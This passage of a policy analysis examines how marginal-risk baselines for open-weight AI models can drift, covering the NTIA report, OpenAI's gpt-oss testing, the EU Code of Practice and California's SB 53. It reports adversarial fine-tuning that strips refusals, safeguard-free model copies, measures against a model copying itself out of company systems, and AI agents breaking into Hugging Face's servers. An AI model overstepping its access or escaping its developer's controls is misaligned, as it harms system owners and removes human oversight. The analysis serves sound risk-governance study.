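Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, supplied the framework that later policy drew on. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other people adapt, such as those behind chatbots and image generators. The paper defines the marginal risk of open ones as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst is supposed to work through six steps:

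1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research on open models had been so contentious because researchers were studying different steps and making different assumptions. For example, one researcher may find that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another points out that the same information is on the internet. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had left steps incomplete. They add that these six studies are insufficient to show an increased risk, though the gaps don't make them wrong.

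They reached different conclusions about two threats in their preliminary analyses. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made such pictures much easier to produce and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop. People would also go on misusing the existing models even if every future one had perfect safeguards.

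Steps 2 and 3 describe a world without any open models. Read literally, this prevents part of the ratchet, because an analyst would compare both the first open model and the twentieth with that world. The baseline would still move as closed models and search engines improved. But Kapoor and colleagues also allow "other relevant reference points", so an analyst can choose a baseline that includes earlier open models. They also say the framework can't settle a release decision by itself, since it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

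### How the US government changed the baseline

The US government took up the idea of marginal risk within months. In July 2024, the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published a report on open weights that recommended monitoring them without mandating restrictions (NTIA, 2024). Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and many other organisations had urged the agency to focus on marginal risk.

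NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. And it must come from future open models "over and above" those whose weights are already widely available.

The third condition introduces a moving baseline, much like the post-AI baseline in the previous section. Taken literally, Kapoor and colleagues' steps would compare a new model with a world without open models, whereas NTIA's condition counts only what the model adds to open models already published.

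NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that restrict release, because a restriction works best on models that nobody has released yet. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. However, the test would restrict a model only if its risks were "substantially greater" than those of existing open models, and NTIA didn't specify how much greater they had to be or set a limit on the total risk.

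NTIA also recognised that evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. By then it is too late to restrict that model, and it has become part of the baseline for the next decision.

### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused harmful requests, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team therefore trained the model to refuse almost no harmful requests, then trained one version to be as capable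 as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The team assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

The open models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2, all from Chinese companies. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The table shows how the specially trained versions of gpt-oss-120b scored.

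| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist know-how in biology | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Higher than all three |
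| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0 percent | Not compared |

The outside biology tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The figure for hacking puzzles is from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). o3 also ranks first on specialist know-how in the model card, but Wallace and colleagues explain that the two documents tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss. On the unpublished procedures, no model reached 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile score among the 12 expert scientists who took the test.

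OpenAI used the results to answer two questions. The first was whether the model's absolute capability reached High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI thought it would not, because on most of the tests some existing open model scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings "contributed to" the decision to release.

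"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares the new model with models already released. This comparison got more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company couldn't intervene after publishing the weights. But a release's permanence is also a reason to worry about total risk, as the paper acknowledges at the end. It warns that a series of open releases could progressively reach high or critical levels without any clear jump, and says that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well.

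### A baseline that moved during the test

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model. SecureBio found that the specially trained gpt-oss generally did better. During this work, Alibaba and Moonshot each released a new model, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. It found them competitive with the specially trained gpt-oss and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Most of the change in the comparison came from adding these two models rather than from OpenAI making gpt-oss safer.

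This was outside drift, since other companies moved the baseline. Updating the comparison was reasonable if attackers could easily use the new models. The update may not have changed the decision, because the model had passed the absolute test and OpenAI might have considered a lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek insignificant. OpenAI didn't state how large an advance would have been significant.

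Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, which understated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without its refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards stop some attackers, that baseline was too high and made gpt-oss look less dangerous.

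Test scores also leave out how easy a model is to use, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end processor and the smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. If an already released model had the same score but needed ten such processors, gpt-oss-120b would make the capability available to more people, yet the test would measure its marginal risk as zero.

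OpenAI let outsiders review its methods. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. But the reviewers only advised, and OpenAI made the decision itself. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's approach sensible on its face but object that it relies on "a moving target" and internal rules, with no external oversight.

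### Looking for a chain of releases

A ratchet would require another developer to cite gpt-oss as its baseline and release something slightly more dangerous.

| Open-weight release | Earlier models the developer cited as a baseline for risk |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, 2025 | Not established |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 (open); o3 (closed) |
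| DeepSeek and Alibaba models released within weeks of gpt-oss | None in any evaluation comparable to OpenAI's, according to Özcan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 2026 | Not established |

"Not established" means the developer may or may not have published a comparison. There is little evidence of a ratchet. OpenAI used three competitors' models as a baseline, but nothing here shows a later developer using gpt-oss the same way.

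Many developers may not be running a counterfactual test at all. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 for four practices suited to the risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. This suggests that few developers had done the testing a careful comparison needs, though it doesn't show which baselines they used.

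When a developer applies a counterfactual test, the baseline includes models that nobody has tested carefully, so availability can rise even if no other developer ever applies such a test.

Developers would struggle to measure the total even if they all wanted to. Users have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, and others may have trained open models to be better at particular tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, partly because testing what an attacker could do to each one takes so much computing power. A developer who compares a new model only with the original releases may miss a more dangerous modified version and so set the baseline too low.

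### Open models follow closed ones

Open models may be getting more capable simply because their developers catch up with the closed frontier after a delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models advancing "in a tight loop". In 2025, for example, DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best closed models again shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead.

Two organisations have estimated the delay. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put it at around three months, averaged across general capabilities. By May 2026, it estimated a delay of four months for the period since January, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than before. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two closed OpenAI models.

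The delay is longer for cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since.

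A delay of this length could produce steady growth without a ratchet. Suppose the best closed model improves by 2 points a month and the best open one is always four months behind. Open models would then be 8 points below the frontier and improve by 24 points a year, regardless of the baseline. If one developer held back a model and a rival released an equally good one a month later, holding it back would have delayed that capability by a month.

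If counterfactual tests controlled open releases, developers would hold back models far more capable than existing open ones, and progress would come in small steps. If open developers were simply following closed ones, their models would jump in capability soon after the closed frontier did. The average delay between closed and open models can't distinguish these patterns, but careful testing is scarce, which favours the second explanation. OpenAI's warning about a series of releases would apply either way, because openly available models become more capable in both cases.

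How long open models take to catch up depends partly on what closed developers do. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. To the extent that open developers rely on it, each closed release makes a later open model easier to build. A closed developer that treats the resulting open model as an independent change in the baseline would be overlooking its own contribution.

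A constant delay also makes comparisons with closed models uninformative. An open model that is always four months behind will always look less capable than the best closed one, even if both have become very dangerous. Closed developers also have controls that open ones lack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safer, because closed models' safeguards can fail too. A fair comparison would use a closed model with safeguards that work only as well as they do in practice.

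The delay gives governments some warning, because tests on today's best closed models show roughly what open ones may do in several months. This partly addresses NTIA's concern that evidence of danger would come too late. NTIA's proposals, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, included tracking this delay and, if the evidence supported it, restricting access to models.

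### Whether defences keep up

More capable open models don't necessarily cause more harm, because defenders improve as well. Kapoor and colleagues mention language models that help programmers find software flaws before attackers do. They assume that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, writing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. It used open-weight models instead.

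Suppose ten releases each raise availability by 5 points, for a total of 50. If defenders cancel 4 of every 5 points, the effective rise is 10. If they cancel only 1 of every 5, it is 40. A test that compares each model only with the one before it finds an increase of 5 every time, so a regulator can't use it to distinguish these two cases.

Defenders also need time, and The Decoder reports that AISI warns the shorter delay in cyber capabilities leaves them less of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. Faster updates might close this gap between publication and delivery, but more researchers looking for flaws would not.

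The balance varies by threat. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, but Kapoor and colleagues saw no comparable defence against fake sexual images. Website operators can remove known pictures but have little control over private groups. Wallace and colleagues want more investment in making society resilient to biological threats, which may take much longer than training a new model.

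### Holding back at a chosen level of capability

A developer could instead decide in advance not to publish the weights of any model that reaches a certain capability level, such as OpenAI's High level, whatever its competitors have released. A closed model at that level can run behind filters and account checks, as ChatGPT Agent did after OpenAI treated it as High in biology, but an attacker can remove the safeguards from an open model.

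The main argument for withholding the weights is that a developer can publish them later but can't take them back once they are out. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years, but has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also do 40 units of harm a year. A year of experience with similar closed models would show whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Expected net benefit over five years |
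|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if the model is safe | 32 |
| Offer it now as a closed service and withdraw it after a year if it is dangerous | 34 |

Publishing the weights immediately is the worst of the three choices because, in the dangerous case, the harm continues for all five years. It still does more good than harm on average, so a developer who looked only at that average might publish them.

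The calculation assumes that no competitor releases an equivalent open model during the year. If one appears after four months, most of the harm happens anyway, and the developer who waited has mainly lost benefits. Waiting therefore helps most when a model is well ahead of every other open model, and least when several equivalents are already available. A level shared by all the leading developers would achieve more than one company's promise, which is why Özcan and colleagues want common standards with clear thresholds for open release. Other proposals would give vetted users access before the public.

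Withholding a model's weights has downsides that Kapoor and colleagues' framework doesn't measure. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines instead of sending patient records to another company. Scientists can study the model directly and repeat an experiment years later, when the developer of a closed model may have retired it. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, and argues that open models could be especially useful where cost and privacy limit access to care. If only a few companies could offer the strongest models, those companies would decide what the models may be used for.

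Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest that further releases will then need new protections, such as training a model to resist later tampering. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that such methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but they consider it too early to give up on the methods.

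A limit tied to biology and hacking would also miss some harm already happening. People can make fake sexual pictures with image models that are nowhere near High on OpenAI's scale. A capability limit on these models would have to cover software that runs on an ordinary phone, and it would come too late for the copies people already have.

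## Baselines written into AI law in Europe and California

A company can change its own baseline whenever it likes, but legislators change theirs less often, and anyone can read the law to see what it permits. The European Union and California both have rules for advanced AI models that depend on what is already available. Europe's rules sometimes count other AI models as available, while California's rule excludes most of them.

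The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories may release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

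### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory can skip some of this work if its new model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the chapter's publication, or its provider has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
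2. The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, and must know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The signatory may disregard a minor increase in scores if it doesn't materially increase the risk. The signatory has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

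The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for harmful manipulation but not for cyberattacks. Where it qualifies, the signatory doesn't have to

- have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release,
- give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or
- publish a summary of its Model Report.

If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also escapes the duty to update the report every six months.

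The company must still identify the risks, run its own tests, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office. The requirements it avoids mostly involve outside scrutiny. If a baseline ratchet developed here, it would therefore loosen the checks on a company's judgment before it loosened the limit on risk.

Models already on sale in July 2025 can be references without having gone through the Code's assessment, much as devices on sale in 1976 could be predicates. The Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. A company that keeps using one of its own models from that period as its reference has a fixed baseline. If it switches to a later model, the baseline moves, but normally only after outsiders have evaluated that model.

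### Can a model accepted by comparison become a reference?

Suppose a company releases three models, and a single score measures how much each could help someone make a biological weapon. Model A has gone through the full assessment, including outside evaluation. The company considers a 3-point increase minor.

| Model | Score | Increase over A | If B can be a reference | If B can't be a reference |
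|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| B | 103 | 3 | Accepted by comparison with A | Accepted by comparison with A |
| C | 106 | 6 | Accepted by comparison with B | Full assessment |

If B can be a reference, the company could continue in the same way and reach 130 with its tenth model after A, without an outside evaluation of any of the ten.

The Code has no explicit rule about such chains. A company could argue that B completed the full assessment, because the Code's appendix exempts B from outside evaluation. But the provision on lost references refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which the company may later have to complete. If parts of B's assessment are missing, B hasn't completed the full process and can't be a reference. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret it in light of its objective of assessing and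 mitigating systemic risk. Excluding B as a reference therefore seems the better reading, though a company could defend the other one until the AI Office or a court rejects it.

Even a chain would still have to satisfy another part of the Code, which requires signatories to define risk tiers by capability and check every model against them, with a safety margin. If the company has set a tier at 105, C crosses it no matter how close it is to B. But the company sets the tiers itself, and nobody outside the company would check C's score.

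### When a reference loses its status

Researchers might discover after release that model A gives far better help with pathogens than its tests suggested. If that makes A's risks unacceptable, A stops being a safe reference model. The company then has six months to find another reference for model B or do all the work that B's status had let it skip. The rules for medical devices are weaker, since a device can remain a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it.

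If the company had also used B as the reference for C, it might claim that C's six months start only when B's end. Each link in the chain would then add another delay. That claim should usually fail, because a discovery about A normally casts doubt on B as well, and B would lose its status immediately.

Companies have the six months to complete the missing assessments. If a company knows that a model's risks are unacceptable, the Code requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, even during those six months.

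### Comparison with competitors

A company must know enough about a model's inner workings to use it as a reference, so it can rarely use a competitor's closed model. The Code assumes that a company has this knowledge of its own models, and of any model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. An open-weight model can meet that condition, but one released after July 2025 can't be a reference, however many people use it, unless its developer has also completed the assessment and reported to the AI Office.

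An older open model, such as DeepSeek R1-0528 from May 2025, might satisfy the date condition. A company would still have to know enough about the model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code doesn't settle whether a signatory may rely on a competitor clause when it decides a risk is acceptable. Signatories write and justify their own acceptance criteria, which apply to risks "stemming from the model". A company could argue that an attack doesn't stem from its model if a rival's model would have enabled the same attack.

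Similarly, the Code's description of biological and cyber risks mentions "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors but doesn't specify whether the baseline is pre-AI or post-AI.

The AI Office has since taken a stricter position. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports on a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026. According to the Office's account, companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements on evidence and procedure. This makes it harder to invoke a competitor clause openly, but the effect on a company that instead builds the comparison into its risk threshold is less clear.

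Regulators may also struggle to notice the difference. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare, partly because they use different baselines. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies don't have to disclose such choices as decisions they made. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

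### The security exemption

The Code also requires signatories to protect their models from theft and unauthorised access, for example by encrypting the parameters and checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them. A model is exempt from all these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

This makes sense for theft, since a criminal has little reason to steal a model that scores 80 when one that scores 90 is free.

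But a single release can exempt many models at once. If five closed models score 60, 75, 85, 95 and 110, and the best open model scores 70, only the closed model at 60 is exempt. If a developer then publishes an open model that scores 100, the closed models at 75, 85 and 95 become exempt too. Their owners don't have to apply to the AI Office, and the change is effectively permanent.

The exemption applies regardless of how safe the open model is or who published it. Read literally, it even covers a model that thieves have posted online. A company can also trigger the exemption by publishing an open model stronger than its older closed ones.

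If open models remain about four months behind closed ones, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, the Code would require companies to secure a new frontier model for only about four months after its release. Companies have commercial reasons to guard their models for longer, so they may keep some of that security after the requirement ends.

The Code doesn't define "inferior" either. Suppose a closed model scores 90 on general ability and 80 on biology, while an open one scores 95 and 70. If models are compared on general ability, the closed model is exempt, and a thief who publishes it raises the best publicly available biology score from 70 to 80. But the glossary limits the comparison to single model versions, so a company can't combine the best scores of several open models to claim the exemption.

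Some of the security measures deal with dangers other than theft by outsiders. They include isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and checks for tampering with training data. The availability of a stronger model online doesn't make it safe for an exempt model to escape. Signatories must still assess and reduce the risk of losing control of an exempt model, but they no longer have to take these specific measures.

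### A moving frontier in the AI Act itself

The AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. If the best models score 100 this year and 140 next year, a model at 100 will no longer be at the frontier, even though it can do everything it could before.

The Act also sets a fixed threshold by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider raising or supplementing the threshold, and to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

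The drafters' approach would let a small AI Office concentrate on new dangers, but it could also remove a model from the rules merely because others had overtaken it. It works best if other laws or better defences deal with the dangers of older models by the time the rules stop covering them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that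 one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Code's comparisons spare companies work mainly in these areas, so the replies could show the Office how often companies rely on the comparisons.

In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) followed in October, but interprets a different part of the Code. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments. None of these steps settles whether reference models can form a chain.

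*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. For example, when a company claims that a model is "similarly safe", it chooses the reference, runs the benchmarks and decides whether an increase is minor.

### California's exclusion for public information

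California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set a maximum risk, so its baseline affects what companies must assess and disclose but doesn't directly limit what they may release.

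A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
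- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that the public can already get. The information must be accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", according to the text reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025). To count as a foundation model under the law, a model must be trained on broad data, as the models behind chatbots are.

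Ten companies could therefore release chatbots that all explain the same step in making a pathogen, and none could cite the other nine to exclude the risk. An eleventh would still have to compare its chatbot with textbooks, research papers and websites, as the first did. For this kind of risk, releasing a model doesn't add it to the baseline, so the second premise of the erosion argument fails.

The result resembles the pre-AI baselines proposed for company policies, but the law limits the type of source and doesn't fix a date. If a textbook published in 2027 includes the missing step, companies can count it towards the baseline. The table applies the law's wording to some possible cases.

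| What the model provides | Where else people can get it | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory procedure | A published textbook | Yes, if the form is substantially similar |
| The same procedure | Only other companies' chatbots | No |
| The same procedure | A website that copied it from a chatbot | Unclear |
| A protein design | A specialised program trained only on protein data | Possibly, since the program may not be a foundation model |
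| Advice on why a user's experiment failed | A textbook with general advice | Probably not, because the form is different |
| An autonomous cyberattack | Free hacking tools | No, because an attack isn't information |

A ratchet is most likely to return through websites that copy a chatbot's answers. If the baseline depends only on where people can now find information, those answers can enter it as soon as somebody posts them. Making it depend on the information's origin would keep them out, but a company would then have to find out who or what wrote the page.

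### Skills and autonomous action

The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, so it doesn't apply to much of what makes a capable model dangerous. A novice with a good textbook may still ruin an experiment, and a model that examines a photograph of the result and explains the mistake supplies some of the skill the novice lacks. A company can't exclude that help by pointing to the textbook if the help takes a substantially different form.

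But the law doesn't specify a baseline for skills or autonomous action. A developer could try to bring competitors back into the comparison by arguing that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that another model could have carried out. The asbestos cases described earlier, in which some courts would hold every mining company liable, provide a counterargument, but it is uncertain whether a California court would treat AI models the same way.

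A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists further exclusions, including lawful activity of the federal government. Another applies when a model works together with other software but doesn't materially contribute to the harm. This second exclusion may matter for AI agents. They act through ordinary programs such as browsers and code editors, so developers may dispute how much of the harm came from the model.

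### The same wording in New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate has the same exclusion as SB 53, including the words "a source other than a foundation model". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. The computing and revenue thresholds also match, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million.

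Companies therefore can't choose a looser baseline by following New York's law instead of California's. They face the same uncertainties in both states. If a California court decided that a website full of chatbot answers counts as a source other than a foundation model, companies would probably cite the decision in New York, although New York's courts wouldn't have to follow it.

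## Which safeguards stop which kind of drift

A baseline ratchet needs four conditions: officials compare each item with what exists at the time, permitted items join the baseline, each permission can add something, and nobody reverses the additions. Most proposed safeguards remove one of these conditions, while a few limit the total added instead. Applying them all to the same sequence of decisions makes them easier to compare.

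### Ten permissions and one outside release

Availability, as in the first section, is the score of the most useful item that a person with bad intentions can get. It starts at 100, and the tolerance is 5. The regulator grants five permissions, each at the highest score its rule allows. Someone beyond the regulator's reach then releases an item that scores 140, and the regulator grants five more permissions, again at the highest score allowed. Under a moving baseline, availability rises to 125, jumps to 140 and ends at 165.

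| Safeguard | Condition it removes | Highest permitted item at the end | Availability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (moving baseline) | None | 165 | 165 |
| Baseline fixed at 100 | Officials compare with what exists now | 105 | 140 |
| Regulator leaves its own permissions out of the baseline | Permitted items join the baseline | 145 | 145 |
| Budget of 15 for all increases | Permissions can add something (until the budget runs out) | 140 | 140 |
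| Ceiling of 120 | Permissions can add something (up to 120) | 120 | 140 |
| Stay 1 point below the most dangerous outside item | Permissions can add something | 139 | 140 |
| Match an accepted safe item at 100 | Permissions can add something | 100 | 140 |
| Review all ten permissions together at the end | Nobody reverses a permission | 145 | 145 |
| Monitoring alone | None | 165 | 165 |

No safeguard keeps the final figure below 140, because the regulator can't refuse the outsider's release. Anything above 140 is self-caused drift, which comes to 25 points with no safeguard and 5 or 0 with most safeguards. The table assumes that one regulator controls everybody except the outsider and that only the best tool matters. Several safeguards do worse when either assumption fails.

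### The cost of a fixed date

A fixed baseline stops self-caused drift completely after the first 5 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours this kind of baseline, comparing what people can do with an AI model against what they can do without one. It rejects making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open release, which it calls a "slippery slope". But it also sees value in comparing a new model with other available models when assessing marginal risk. The two positions are compatible if the comparison with other models is only one factor in the decision.

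The rule has the drawback described in the first section. After the outside release, the regulator refuses an item at 130, and the customers who wanted it take the one at 140 instead. If the refused item came with customer checks and the other did not, the rule may also have made the public slightly less safe.

Officials could reduce this problem by resetting the baseline only on announced dates, after deciding whether to accept the whole rise since the last reset. In the example, they might reset it to 140 and cut the tolerance to zero. The item at 130 would then pass, and availability would stay at 140. Officials would have to defend accepting a rise of 40 points, which is harder than defending 5 more.

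### When every developer is somebody else's outsider

A regulator can leave its own permissions out of the baseline by setting it at what people could get if the regulator had refused every application. Before the outside release, that baseline is 100, so nothing above 105 passes. After the release, the baseline is 140 and the limit is 145. The rolling technical threshold proposed for chip exports works this way, since American sales to China don't raise it directly. This rule keeps up with outside progress, so it avoids the wasteful refusals that a fixed-date baseline causes, and the regulator's own permissions can cause at most 5 points of drift.

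This safeguard fails when several developers each apply it to themselves, like the two companies in the first section that kept releasing 5 points above each other. In the sequence used here, companies A and B take turns releasing and reach 125. After the outsider releases at 140, they climb from 145 to 165, just as they would without a safeguard.

The problem is worse if companies also count the releases they expect from competitors, a danger that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises. Suppose A and B each plan to release 5 points above what they expect from the other. If A expects 120 from B, it plans for 125, so B plans for 130, and A then revises its plan to 135. No pair of plans satisfies both companies, and they can justify any level before either has released anything.

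When there are only two companies, either one can stop this drift by itself. If A stays at 105, B can go to 110 and then has nothing new to respond to. If there is a third company, C, it and B can keep raising each other's baselines after A has stopped.

An agreement would have to treat every member's releases as inside the group. A and B would then behave like the single regulator in the table and end at 145. California's SB 53 does something similar for information by leaving every foundation model out of the baseline, whoever made it. For other capabilities, the members would need a common starting level and the same tests, or B could claim that A's item at 105 was really at 112. They would also need a way to check each other's results.

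The ratchet can also start again if C stays outside an agreement between A and B. C can respond to their 105 with 110, which then lets A and B go to 115. To prevent this, A and B would have to decide whether C's release was a response to their own and, if so, exclude it from the baseline.

*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of how far developers are from a common standard. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so they don't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but without shared tests nobody could rule it out.

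The same report recommends that government AI safety institutes develop risk thresholds and testing methods together, because formal international standards take too long. That would supply the common measure, but the institutes had different priorities when the report appeared. Britain's focused on the most advanced models, Singapore's seemed to focus more on particular applications, and the American institute's direction was uncertain.

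### Budgets need rules for spending and sharing

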